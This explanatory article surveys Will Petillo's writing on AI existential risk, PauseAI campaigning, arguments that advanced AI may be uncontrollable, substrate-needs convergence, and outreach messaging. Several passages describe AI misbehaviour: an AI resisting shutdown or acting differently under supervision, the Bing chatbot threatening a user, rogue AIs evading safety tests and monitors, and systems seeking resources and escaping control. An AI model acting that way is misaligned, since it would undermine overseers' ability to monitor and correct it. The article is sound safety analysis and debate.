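# Will Petillo's explanations of AI risk for newcomers and views on outreach messaging

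## Who Will Petillo is and what the posts cover

Will Petillo is a former video game programmer who volunteers for PauseAI, an international organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. He welcomes its new members and writes about AI risk on LessWrong, a community blog for discussing reasoning, philosophy and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, created the blog. Some of Petillo's posts explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. Others defend public campaigning to readers who mostly accept the danger but doubt that protests and leaflets are a sensible response.

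### Existential risk and alignment

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. For AI, the worry centres on whether anyone could direct a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to.

*Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* contains one of the clearer explanations in Petillo's output of why alignment is hard, which isn't obvious to newcomers. Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of safe AI, gave Petillo two reasons. The first is that human values are a very small target. Love, friendship and a sense of beauty arose from accidents of evolution on one planet, and they are a tiny part of the range of values a mind could have. The second is that trial and error tends to find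 capability without finding alignment. Evolution is a crude search process, yet it eventually produced the human brain, because competence is useful in an open environment whatever its purpose. No similar pressure pushes a system towards human values, so developers could build very capable systems well before they know how to direct them.

Petillo pointed out that today's models learn from human writing. Kosoy agreed that this helps, but she thinks that protection against dangerous AI will require other AI that models the world and plans better than any human, and it is unclear whether values learned by imitation would persist so far outside the training data.

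### PauseAI and its request

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. On its page for recruits, PauseAI demands that politicians and companies pause the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) until international safety agreements exist. In practice, the demand concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a few companies train at very high cost.

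Petillo described PauseAI's proposal in more detail to Jacob Haimes in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, a podcast interview from 22 May 2025. The proposal resembles a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. PauseAI instead asks for a pause that lasts as long as necessary. It also leaves the definition of the frontier somewhat open, because a limit on computing power could go out of date if companies started to get their gains from better algorithms or from further training after the main run. Petillo calls this a necessary vagueness. The proposal focuses on training partly because large runs happen in few places and under few owners, whereas a technology that has already spread has to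 be governed everywhere at once.

When Petillo joined PauseAI about six months after its founding, it was little more than a server on the chat platform Discord, and Meindertsma did most of the work. It has grown a good deal since. PauseAI says it held coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and that its demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 was its largest up to then.

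PauseAI US is easily confused with PauseAI, the international organisation for which Petillo does onboarding work. In the interview, Petillo described Holly Elmore as a core founder in "the US branch" and credited Elmore with the view that AI safety needed protests because ordinary people can grasp the central ideas and have a right to a say. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI US as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

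### From a level editor to onboarding

Before PauseAI, Petillo worked as a teacher, a paralegal in an intellectual property law office, a semiconductor engineer and then a game programmer. He had read Yudkowsky on AI ten or fifteen years earlier and found it interesting but wasn't sure it was true. The release of ChatGPT made the subject seem much nearer, and his first response was technical.

*Unity Gridworlds*, Petillo's earliest post on LessWrong, presents a tool that grew out of his former work. In 2017 DeepMind published a set of simple grid-based environments that represent dangerous situations with future AI. One tests whether an AI will let people shut it down, and another tests whether it behaves differently under supervision. Petillo rebuilt these in Unity, a free game engine with millions of users, and added a point-and-click editor so that people without specialist training could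 design their own experiments. Training an agent in a simple environment takes 5 to 15 minutes on a home computer, and the user can watch it happen. In Petillo's demonstration, which was about risky strategies with high rewards, the agent found a high-reward strategy during training and then dropped it, for reasons he could not identify. This is more a demonstration of the tool than a finding about AI, but it illustrates why he wanted people to watch training as well as read the charts.

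He showed this work at a virtual AI safety "unconference" and for a while helped another participant with a project on limited goals. The project aimed to create an algorithm that would convert any open-ended instruction into one with a limit, so that the system would pursue a goal only up to that limit and then stop. The event also led to *Guardians of Alignment*, a series of video interviews with people whose ideas Petillo thought deserved a larger audience. The series includes the conversation with Kosoy.

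These projects changed Petillo's mind about where the problem lay. None of the volunteers' ideas struck him as a solution, but the volunteers seemed to be trying to understand the problem deeply. He did not get that impression from OpenAI and the other large companies, whose plan, as he understood it, was to develop AI until it could do alignment research and then hand it the problem. But the companies had the money, and a volunteer's better idea would make little difference if a worse one received all the funding. Economics and policy decide what gets funded, so Petillo describes tech as "downstream of policy" in the interview with Haimes.

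*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* argues that policy decisions determine the speed of AI development and that public opinion determines which policies are viable. The post is an April Fools' joke, but Petillo made the same case seriously on the podcast. A lobbyist in Washington had told him that politicians of both parties tended to agree with the arguments and then do nothing. When the lobbyist asked what it would take for them to lead on the issue, they generally answered that they needed to know their constituents would support them. One said that ten letters from the district within a week, asking for AI to slow down, would shift their position. A state-level representative gave Petillo a similar number. The reasoning is that very few people write, so a representative takes each letter to stand for many people who care but stay silent. A short personal letter therefore counts for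 more than a click on a petition, because it shows effort.

The argument is that public pressure affects policy, which in turn affects the kind of alignment work that gets done. The first link rests on a couple of politicians' forecasts of their own behaviour, made without specific promises. It seems reasonable to treat the number ten as a hint that letters are scarce, not as an estimate of what they achieve. The second link is more plausible as a general claim about incentives, though Petillo's comparison of volunteers with companies is an impression from a small circle of people he met.

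Kosoy partly agrees. She told Petillo that if campaigners succeed in delaying dangerous AI, they will only have gained time that somebody still has to use, and she thinks the most important use is mathematical theory. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since policy may determine whether good alignment research gets a chance but can't replace that research.

Petillo joined PauseAI's server partly to argue, after seeing a link about a protest in California that he feared would backfire. The members had thought about it more than he expected. By May 2025 he was volunteering close to full time as leader of the onboarding team, one of several teams at PauseAI. The work consists of messaging new members who tick a box offering help (about 5 per cent reply), answering questions, and matching people with tasks. Much of what Petillo reports about newcomers' worries comes from these conversations,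 and so from people who had already gone looking for PauseAI.

### Inside game, outside game and organisation

Petillo sorts activism into three kinds, according to whom the activist deals with. The inside game is persuading people in power directly, mainly by lobbying. The outside game is building public pressure on them through protests, leaflets, local meetings and approaches to journalists and influencers. Organisation is work within the group, such as settling disagreements, handling logistics and getting everyone else to cooperate. Petillo places himself mostly in this third category.

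Each calls for a different temperament, in his view. Outside work rewards boldness, inside work rewards detailed strategy, and organising takes some humility because it means letting other people get the attention. He thinks a lot of confusion about activism comes from judging one kind of work by the standards of another. Compromise is the clearest example, since a lobbyist does well to ask for a small step in the right direction, but a public campaign makes a serious mistake if it pretends that step is all it wants.

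Lobbying and mass movements also need each other. A lobbyist with a list of constituents sorted by postcode gets more attention than one without. A mass movement without lobbying has what Petillo calls a bit of a pyramid scheme about it, because activists recruit activists, who recruit more activists, and it is never clear how this changes a law. Lobbying gives the recruiting a purpose, and small wins help keep members involved.

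California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to produce safety documentation and protected whistleblowers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Haimes had read the bill closely and thought it had no force. Petillo agreed that it was weak and would not fix the things that worry him, but supported it as a step towards stronger rules. He also saw some value in the veto because it made the bill's opponents spend money and show publicly where they stood, which a movement can use to win sympathy.

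This argument has some merit, but it is hard to test because it counts both a bill's passage and its defeat as progress. Longterm Wiki lists no documented policy wins for PauseAI, so the claim that outside pressure leads to policy results remains mostly theoretical for this organisation.

### Petillo's views and PauseAI's

Petillo gave the May 2025 interview in a personal capacity. PauseAI calls for a pause but asks its members to agree on rather little, and the belief that AI threatens human existence fairly soon is Petillo's own. Many members share it, but others don't and joined because of harms they can already see.

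Petillo describes the membership as a big tent. It includes techno-optimists, who think technology usually turns out well and regard AI as the exception, and techno-pessimists, who think recent technology has damaged collective decision-making in general. Some members are conservatives concerned about national security, and some are liberals concerned about bias or the environment. So the more ambitious arguments in the posts are best read as Petillo's and not as the organisation's platform. This applies above all to the argument that nobody could keep sufficiently advanced AI safe indefinitely.

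### A guide to the posts

*Unity Gridworlds* and the Kosoy interview both appeared by May 2024. *Unity Gridworlds* is for safety researchers and for game developers new to AI safety, while the Kosoy interview introduces beginners to highly mathematical research. A later interview with Robert Kralisch covers the theory that language models are best understood as simulators of characters. Petillo opens it with an example that general readers can follow without knowing any theory, the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which threatened one user and insisted to another that it had been a "good Bing".

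*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, published between the two interviews, is for LessWrong readers who assume that solving alignment would be enough. It supposes that a superintelligence is aligned, then explains substrate-needs convergence, the argument that self-sustaining machinery drifts towards whatever keeps it going, and so towards conditions that humans cannot survive. In the discussion, Petillo, who posts as WillPetillo, said that he was summarising other people's arguments. *Lenses of Control*, published before April 2025, approaches the same topic differently. It followed an exchange with a reader who seemed to have different failures in mind.

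The later posts on danger vary in how much they require of the reader. A sequence that includes *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* is for people following the technical debate who wonder whether chatbots have made the old fears obsolete. Will Petillo answers that companies are building goal-directed behaviour back into their systems because it is economically useful. *The Techno-Pessimist Lens* covers general attitudes to technology, and a separate essay, which starts from a book by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that advanced AI may be uncontrollable.

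The posts on campaigning address a different audience. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* appeared on 1 April 2025 and proposes that PauseAI and the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, adopt each other's tactics. A serious rebuttal followed that month for forum readers who thought the joke had a point. Petillo has expressed surprise at how few of these readers engage with outreach. In *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, he says this is partly because the people inclined towards outreach have already left for groups like PauseAI. In the same collection, under a comment about handing out flyers, a reader named Kabir Kumar reports knowing several talented researchers who came to alignment through PauseAI, which suggests that people also move from outreach into research.

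*Abstraction Equivocation*, which Petillo had published by early September 2026, is addressed to critics of pause proposals. It came out soon after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Petillo complains that people reject such proposals over details they have only assumed.

The posts described here are on LessWrong. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and the posts at the top of its *PauseAI* topic page are by other campaigners, including Joseph Miller and Holly Elmore.

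## The argument that advanced AI may not stay under control

Most research on AI safety assumes that alignment has a solution, even if nobody has found it yet. Petillo questions this assumption in an essay that starts from Roman Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He doesn't follow Yampolskiy closely, and the last part of the essay is mostly his own reasoning. The essay's central claim, uncontrollability, is that people may be unable to keep a sufficiently advanced AI safe indefinitely, whatever its design.

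### Apparent and genuine impossibility

Petillo uses different meanings of "impossible" to explain why flying machines, which once seemed impossible, could be built and perpetual motion machines can't. People who call something impossible often mean only that they can't see a way to do it, which is weak evidence that it can't be done. An inescapable contradiction is much stronger evidence, but it is hard to recognise because many contradictions disappear when someone looks at the problem differently. Thinking about the problem more broadly may reveal new kinds of solution, and breaking it into parts may show that there was no conflict. A contradiction is genuine when the principles behind it are general enough to rule out both possibilities.

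By this standard, the essay does not show that controlling advanced AI is impossible. The case against perpetual motion rests on the conservation of energy, and Petillo has no principle of similar standing for AI. He points instead to slow progress. After years of work, researchers don't agree on how hard the problem is, have no clear path to solving it, and keep finding new problems. Petillo concedes that this does not prove impossibility. Progress would probably look much the same if the problem were merely hard and underfunded, so it is weak evidence that control is impossible. His weaker conclusion, that researchers shouldn't dismiss impossibility out of hand, seems reasonable.

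### Why control might require comprehension

Petillo treats alignment as a form of control. People usually control a system by constraining it, but intelligent systems find ways around obstacles, and an AI more intelligent than its operators should be especially good at this. The usual answer is to give the AI good values so that it doesn't need constraints. Petillo replies that human values are too complex to reduce to clear rules. This objection is weaker for current models, which learn mostly from examples, but Kosoy's doubt that values learned this way would persist outside the training data still applies.

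The essay divides an AI into a part that pursues goals and a part that controls the first, whether the control is external or internal. The controlling part has to work in all conditions, forever. If the AI is too powerful for external control, the internal control also has to work on the first try, but software always has bugs.

Designing such a control system requires understanding what it controls, and no single mind can fully understand a very intelligent system. Engineers usually get around this by solving one part at a time and then joining the solutions. That works if the parts behave much the same alone as they do together. In a complex system they don't, because their interactions produce behaviour that studying each part alone would not reveal. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start lead to very different results. If a system is both complex and chaotic, a simplified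 model can go badly wrong. Leaving out a connection that looks unimportant causes errors in rare cases, which then spread to common ones.

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has not produced a complete account of how a large model works, so full comprehension looks out of reach for now. But control may not require it. A tool that detected only some warning signs could still help people monitor a model they didn't fully understand. Such a tool would not be enough for Petillo, because his argument is about systems whose primary defence must never fail.

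Partial tools might also give false comfort. Petillo, posting as WillPetillo, has suggested that safety tests catch the clumsiest rogue AIs first, so the ones that pass are the most cautious and dangerous. His argument depends on companies doing only the minimum needed to avoid a public backlash. A monitor that reads internal activity may be harder to fool than a test of behaviour, but it is unclear how much harder.

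### The graph and the three failures

Even if a safe superintelligence is possible, developers would have to find the design and keep the AI within safe limits indefinitely, using only the conditions they set at the start. Petillo illustrates this with a graph. The vertical axis shows capability, and the horizontal axis shows the range of possible designs at each level. At every level, a narrow band of designs benefits humanity and a much wider range does not. At low capability, most designs outside the band break, don't sell or do only small-scale damage. At high capability, designs with the same flaws become destructive.

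A real AI would cover an area of this graph and could be beneficial in some ways and destructive in others. Petillo also says that gradients would be more accurate than his sharp lines. He assumes that the beneficial band is narrow, which is close to Kosoy's point that human values are a small target, and the graph is not independent evidence for this assumption.

The essay describes three ways to end up in the destructive region:

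1. **Bad design.** Developers try to build something beneficial and fail. Most safety research concerns this.
2. **Malicious builders.** Terrorists, hackers or tyrannical governments build a destructive AI on purpose.
3. **Drift over time.** An AI starts out safe, but competitive pressure or its own unpredictable changes move it out of the safe region.

Society could avoid catastrophe by becoming more robust as quickly as AI becomes more capable, so that badly behaved systems stay harmless. Otherwise, AI has to remain in the beneficial band, which requires protection against all three failures. First, designers need a sound method and incentives that don't reward recklessness. Second, either coordination has to restrict which AIs people build, or beneficial AIs have to make the destructive ones harmless. Third, AIs must never drift, either because they lack the properties that cause drift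 or because their control systems prevent it without drifting themselves.

Petillo considers several of these conditions immediately implausible. He doubts that society could keep up with unrestrained development, or that it would leave designers enough time to solve such hard problems. He also doubts that, without governance, companies would have good incentives or anything would limit the range of AIs built. These doubts are fairly persuasive, but they all concern unrestrained or ungoverned development. A well-governed world might meet the same conditions, so his doubts support regulation more than they support the claim that advanced AI can't be controlled. Petillo concludes that people should ask which AIs can be made safely, which leads into his case for a pause.

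The condition about drift is different because it might fail even under good governance. Petillo says little about why in the essay, but he covers this at length in his posts on substrate-needs convergence (SNC).

### Substrate-needs convergence, premise by premise

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* starts with an aligned superintelligence (ASI) because an unaligned one would probably kill everyone for simpler reasons. Petillo wrote the summary with editing help from Remmelt, a proponent of SNC. The argument has nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

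1. No system can fully sense, model and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even an ASI can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the ASI more inclined to grow than it intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those parts over the ones that serve its original goals.
5. Resisting this selection takes more control than any system can have.
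6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the others.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The ASI therefore expands and eventually destroys biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Petillo says he is presenting the argument as plausible, not judging whether it is true, though he became less sceptical as he understood it better. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, his introduction to the series, the theory itself holds that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

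The first two premises are the easiest to accept. Sensors are noisy and simulations leave things out, so even an ASI will face unintended consequences.

Premises 3, 4 and 6 treat the ASI as a population of components. Evolution in this sense can act on code learned from new inputs, changes in hardware, or new connections between existing parts, so it doesn't need genes. The ASI would suppress many unwanted variants, much as the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some might protect themselves well enough to persist. Petillo leaves open whether an ASI would do this better or worse than the immune system. This matters a great deal because the argument would fail at this step if an ASI suppressed variants well enough.

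Petillo spends little time on premises 7 and 8. He notes that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But people already live on the same planet as chip factories, so this alone doesn't show that the two can't coexist. In the comments, Petillo asked whether SNC would apply to bioengineered creatures doing the work of advanced AI, and Remmelt answered that it would to a limited extent or not at all. The argument therefore depends on what the AI is made of, and high intelligence alone is not enough.

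Several participants in the discussion agreed that premise 5, on the limits of control, is the main crux. Petillo says proving it is beyond the scope of his post. A reader who asked for a link to the proof received a long explanation of why the reasoning takes patience to follow.

Petillo supports premise 5 by contrasting the pressure of a gas, which is predictable because the random movements of its atoms average out, with the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, which are unpredictable over long periods because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an ASI can't predict the effects of its actions well enough to control them. But control doesn't always require long-range prediction. Engineers keep the James Webb Space Telescope near an unstable point with small thruster burns every few weeks, correcting errors before they grow. A defender of SNC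 could reply that the telescope doesn't rewrite the procedure for correcting it, whereas an ASI that learns might change its own control system. This seems a better basis for premise 5 than unpredictability alone.

### Why engineering experience may not settle the matter

One reader objected that small errors don't have to compound, because people run many systems with very low failure rates and an ASI could devote extra resources to backups. Petillo wrote *Lenses of Control* partly in response. It distinguishes two kinds of control. Wide-to-narrow control means getting a system to do what its designer intended, such as stopping a jet from crashing. Narrow-to-wide control means managing the system's effects on the rest of the world, including how those effects change later designs.

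Engineers have done much better at the first kind. Petillo's most striking example of the second is the plough. It increased food production, which contributed to dense populations, social classes and large-scale warfare. These in turn created demand for further inventions. An ASI would have to anticipate such effects across the whole world, using a model that included itself.

The plough shows that a useful invention can have enormous consequences that its makers didn't consider. It is weaker evidence about an ASI that looks for such consequences and tries to correct them. Petillo answers that evolution acts on every part of a system all the time, so it will exploit any flaw, while the control system has to suppress every dangerous variant.

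*The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* compares three ways of picturing an advanced AI. Someone who imagines a clever robot may expect it to fly off into space and leave humans alone. A puppet-master in charge of factories and robot swarms has more reason to use Earth's resources, but seems to have little to fear from its own machines. In SNC, the AI is closer to Hari Seldon, who predicts the course of history in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and steers it with small nudges. Unlike Seldon, a real AI would face disruption at every scale, and its predictions would keep failing. Petillo ends by asking readers which picture they reject, and whether a sufficiently intelligent psychohistorian could manage the chaos.

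### Objections from Dakara and Prometheus

The longest exchange under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is with the commenter Dakara, who disputes several premises. Dakara objects to premise 4 by pointing out that evolution isn't all-powerful, since modern humans have fewer children than earlier generations despite selection for reproduction. Dakara also doubts that future AI will be a population of components.

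Dakara's main reply to premise 5 is that an ASI could build 100 layers of defence. If one layer malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it and the ASI would replace it, so evolution would have to defeat every layer at once. This is a strong objection if the layers fail independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault, the chance that all 100 miss it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a single change has a 1 per cent chance of disabling every layer, the overall risk stays at about 1 per cent however many layers the ASI adds. The disagreement is partly about whether learning and drift would produce such shared failures.

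Dakara also replies that an aligned ASI could understand the SNC argument and avoid the danger. It could stop modifying itself, move to a distant galaxy, or help humanity for 20 years and then destroy itself. Petillo asks at what point such a system stops being an ASI. Dakara doesn't mind if it does, as long as the outcome is good. Petillo's stronger response is that if safety depends on an AI limiting itself, somebody else will build one without the limits. The safe AI could try to prevent this, but it would need a great deal of power, which would bring back the problem of control. This response depends on competition between developers as well as on evolution within a machine.

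Dakara also asks what standard alignment has to meet, since humans can't predict everything either and might go extinct sooner without an aligned ASI than with one. Petillo answers that humans depend on the natural world and so have a lasting reason to protect it, which a self-sufficient AI would not have. He adds, correctly, that SNC could be true even if humanity destroyed itself first, but this doesn't answer Dakara's question about whether humanity has a better chance with an aligned ASI or without one.

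Forrest, another defender of SNC, argued that the limits are mathematical because no program can determine in general whether a program has a given property, such as alignment. The claim resembles Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about deciding how programs behave. But Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every possible program. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check. So the theorem doesn't establish premise 5 without a further argument that no useful ASI could have such a design.

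Petillo granted that an ASI's values would work against drift and that its security systems would probably defeat human hackers. He wanted readers to recognise the kind of challenge those systems would face, so that people could investigate which of the two forces was stronger. Dakara agreed with him on this, and their exchange ended on fairly good terms.

Prometheus, another commenter, made a related objection with a story. A villager who cares about his neighbours is bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will turn into a monster and kill them. He would kill himself first, and a more capable man would also make sure that no werewolf could bite anyone again. Prometheus argued that an aligned ASI that expected to become dangerous should likewise shut itself down.

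Petillo thinks this depends on timing. An ASI still inside a lab might only have to persuade its operators not to build such systems. For one already deployed worldwide, it might be too late, because shutting down would favor whichever components were hardest to switch off. An ASI that wanted to prevent others from being built would have to be widely deployed first, which Petillo calls a grey area. He also notes that the story assumes an ASI that chooses actions by their consequences, and Prometheus agreed that this is an assumption.

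Petillo later wrote a dialogue in which a sceptical part of his mind and a part that defends SNC discuss whether the theory matters in practice. Nine premises are too many for a conversation with a passer-by, so this argument is mainly for readers who already know the field.

### A formula for the disagreement

During the exchange with Dakara, Petillo offered a compact version of the dilemma:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

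Here y is AI's impact on the world (positive is good) and x is AI's capability. The exponent a describes how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and b describes how fast the area it needs to control grows. The values in the table are illustrative and are not Petillo's.

| Capability (x) | Impact (y) if a = 1 and b = 2 | Impact (y) if a = 2 and b = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
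| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the middle column, the area to be controlled grows faster than control does. A weak AI is beneficial, but a powerful one does increasing harm. Swapping the exponents reverses the result, and AI becomes safer as it gets more capable. The formula therefore supports the conclusion that advanced AI is uncontrollable only if b is greater than a.

Petillo identifies two premises. The first is that b is greater than a, which Dakara's layered defences challenge. The second is that an AI with x below 1 can't do anything important enough to prevent disaster, such as stopping others from building dangerous AI. Proposals for an AI that limits its own actions challenge this premise. Petillo says he isn't sure what would prove either premise, and that the mathematics he had seen on the subject was too complex for him to follow at the time.

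The formula's crossing point is at x = 1 only because its two terms have equal weight. If control started with a tenfold advantage, so that y = 10x − x², impact would stay positive until x reached 10. So knowing that b is greater than a isn't enough to work out how capable an AI could become before the danger outweighed the benefit. The formula also has no term for time, although SNC is about gradual drift, and it assumes that a and b stay constant as AI changes. Petillo deliberately leaves out selfish, careless or malicious people. It seems best to use the formula to find where people disagree, not to make predictions.

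### The p(doom) calculator

Petillo has built a tool with a similar purpose. People in AI safety often talk about p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. In *It's Dangerous to Calculate p(doom) Alone, Take This*, he says that a percentage suggests more precision than intuition can provide, so it is often more honest to use phrases such as "more likely than not". He considers numbers useful for seeing how several beliefs fit together.

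His Probability Calculator lets users map claims and connect them with AND, OR and NOT. They set the probabilities of the most basic claims with a slider, and the program calculates the rest. For example, suppose catastrophe requires that developers build AGI (80 per cent), alignment remains unsolved (50 per cent), and people fail to contain rogue AIs (50 per cent). Combining these with AND gives 20 per cent.

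Users can also allow for factors they haven't thought of. A "skepticism" slider acts as an extra requirement, so setting it to 0.9 would lower the example's 20 per cent to 18 per cent. A "leniency" slider acts as an alternative route to the same outcome, so setting it to 0.1 would instead raise the 20 per cent to 28 per cent.

The calculator cannot represent correlations, because Petillo wants every connection to have a causal explanation. In the example, simple multiplication gives 20 per cent, but the answer would be 40 per cent if alignment remained unsolved in exactly the cases where containment failed.

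Petillo accepts that the inputs are guesses and describes the tool as a means of expression, not evidence. He recommends that people use it to show their reasoning and find exactly where they disagree. For instance, someone who rejects SNC because of premise 5 could give that premise a low probability and explain why, without arguing about the other eight.

The comments on the post show why this could help. One reader asked whether "doom" includes a future in which humans survive but AI permanently prevents them from reaching its level of development. Another thought it would be a good outcome if humans kept the solar system and AI took the rest. The first reader replied that optimists who put p(doom) at 10 to 20 per cent might implicitly put existential risk at 90 to 98 per cent, if existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Petillo suggested giving each definition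 its own place on the map so people could see which one they were disputing.

He has found it hard to build useful maps himself. He wants to fudge the numbers and hide the sources of his opinions behind a good story, and he can't do that with the calculator.

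## Choosing which risks to raise with which audience

Petillo's views on which AI risks to mention when campaigning in public come mostly from talking to people in the street and to new PauseAI members.

### Handing out flyers

In *Explaining the Joke*, the serious follow-up to his April Fools' post, Petillo writes that ordinary people are much easier to talk to about AI than people immersed in the technology. He says nobody likes flyers, but passers-by become much more interested when they hear that this one is about AI. "Everyone hates AI," he writes, and the people who are most sceptical at first think he is promoting it. He says the strongest pushback comes from people who think social change is impossible.

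Roughly a quarter to a half of the people Petillo has spoken to are open to the idea of existential risk or have already heard of it. Most of the others don't argue, but he can tell that the message isn't getting through. They listen much more closely when he talks about unemployment, military uses or deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings).

These are impressions from a sample that nobody recorded. Petillo says they match the reports of basically everyone who has done this, but those people are also campaigners. People who stop to talk are probably more interested than those who walk past. If one passer-by in ten stops, half of those who stop is 5 per cent of all passers-by. Some people may also hide their disagreement out of politeness.

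*The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a post by Thane Ruthenis, urges AI safety advocates to address the general public. In the comments, Petillo invited sceptics to check public reactions themselves by getting a T-shirt, handing out flyers somewhere busy, and using a clipboard to track whatever interested them, chosen in advance. A commenter called trevor replied, in capitals, that nobody should write on the clipboard while the other person is talking. Writing might affect the answers, so trevor would treat it as an experimental condition rather than the baseline. This is a fair point, though a volunteer could avoid the problem by making notes after each person leaves. Ruthenis, who had been pressing PauseAI's supporters for evidence about how bystanders react, thanked Petillo for exactly the sort of information he was looking for.

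### A pilot study and some older polls

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, has tried to measure how people respond to short explanations. Wilson recruited 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and family and the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' warnings
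- an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally and seek resources as a means to them
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it
- a story in which people gradually lose control to AI systems

The reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 per cent who were "much more concerned". About 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

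These results are encouraging for campaigners, but the design can't show how much the reading changed anyone's mind. Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand, so the figures are people's own estimates of how much their concern had changed, and there was no comparison group that read something unrelated. Participants who had just read a warning about AI could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for, and a fifth of them knew Wilson personally. It is also unclear whether the concern lasted.

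The four groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on concern (p = 0.179) or regulation (p = 0.400). Wilson describes the effect on concern as moderate, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228, but this statistic measures how much the groups differed from one another, not how much reading any of the texts changed people's views. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest on both questions and the text on literal goals scored lowest. That pattern is worth testing in a larger study but is not yet a reason to prefer one message.

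For the wider public, Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 22 per cent of US adults thought it moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In a similar YouGov poll, 17 per cent thought AI-caused extinction very likely and 27 per cent somewhat likely, or 44 per cent in total. These figures are close to Petillo's estimate of a quarter to a half, which makes it more believable, although the polls measured whether people think extinction is likely, not whether they are open to the idea in conversation.

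Other results from the 2023 survey fit his account less well. People generally expected AI to do more good than harm, which is hard to reconcile with everyone hating it. Opinion may have become more negative since then, or people who dislike AI may be more likely to stop for a flyer. The survey also found that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI risks, even though 67 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people.

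Wilson explains this gap by saying that people don't understand the risks. They may instead see the danger but think nothing can be done, which would match the pushback Petillo describes. If so, telling people more about the danger wouldn't help much, and campaigners would do better to show them how they could influence the outcome.

Wilson found friends and family harder to persuade than Petillo's account suggests. Some said that people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. Wilson had some success replying that no law of nature guarantees humans will always survive, and that public concern helped to reduce the nuclear danger. Others asked why a machine without desires would turn against anyone. It helped to tell them that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

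Dislike of AI can also make people less receptive to warnings about it. A commenter under Ruthenis's post described employees whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work and then blame them for the failures. These employees are sick of AI, but a campaigner who tells them it is improving quickly sounds just like their boss.

### One request for people with different worries

PauseAI keeps its mixed membership together by asking for one thing, a pause. Petillo told Haimes that it is difficult to rally a movement around the question of which uses of AI are acceptable, because it involves many fine distinctions and people draw the line in different places. A pause would give people time to work through those disagreements. In *Abstraction Equivocation*, he also says that PauseAI's proposals have often concerned broad goals because everyone can engage with these.

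Da Rui and Fournes, who set out PauseAI's strategy in 2026, also think a movement needs one clear demand. They want language and alliances that work across mainstream politics. But they keep their distance from general anti-AI sentiment, because they fear its more violent fringe and don't want the public to see PauseAI as opposed to progress. People who dislike all modern technology can join, but PauseAI doesn't want to campaign on their behalf.

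Petillo's main reason for avoiding party politics is what happened to environmentalism, an account he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Environmentalism in the United States was once politically neutral or even leaned right. As Democrats became more receptive, some activists put more effort into persuading them, while the oil lobby worked on conservatives. The issue became partisan, which put a firm limit on its support. Petillo also borrows from Roger Hallam of the climate group Extinction Rebellion the idea that a movement grows fastest when its members are alike, but soon runs out of similar people to recruit. By then, newcomers from other backgrounds feel out of place. Petillo's solution is to let subgroups form with their own habits of conversation.

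Optimists and pessimists about technology need different arguments, because pessimists already expect AI to be dangerous, while optimists have to be persuaded that it is an exception. For optimists, Petillo suggests presenting AI as a new form of intelligence rather than as one more technology.

Petillo has also written a sympathetic case for the pessimists, with three main claims. Modern people live at the expense of factory-farmed animals, vanished species and destroyed indigenous cultures. Several threats to human survival have appeared within about a century, after some 300,000 years without them, so the timing is probably no coincidence. And it isn't clear that people today are happier than their distant ancestors. One of several mechanisms he suggests is that a technology that gives its users an advantage becomes compulsory for everyone else, even if everyone ends up worse off.

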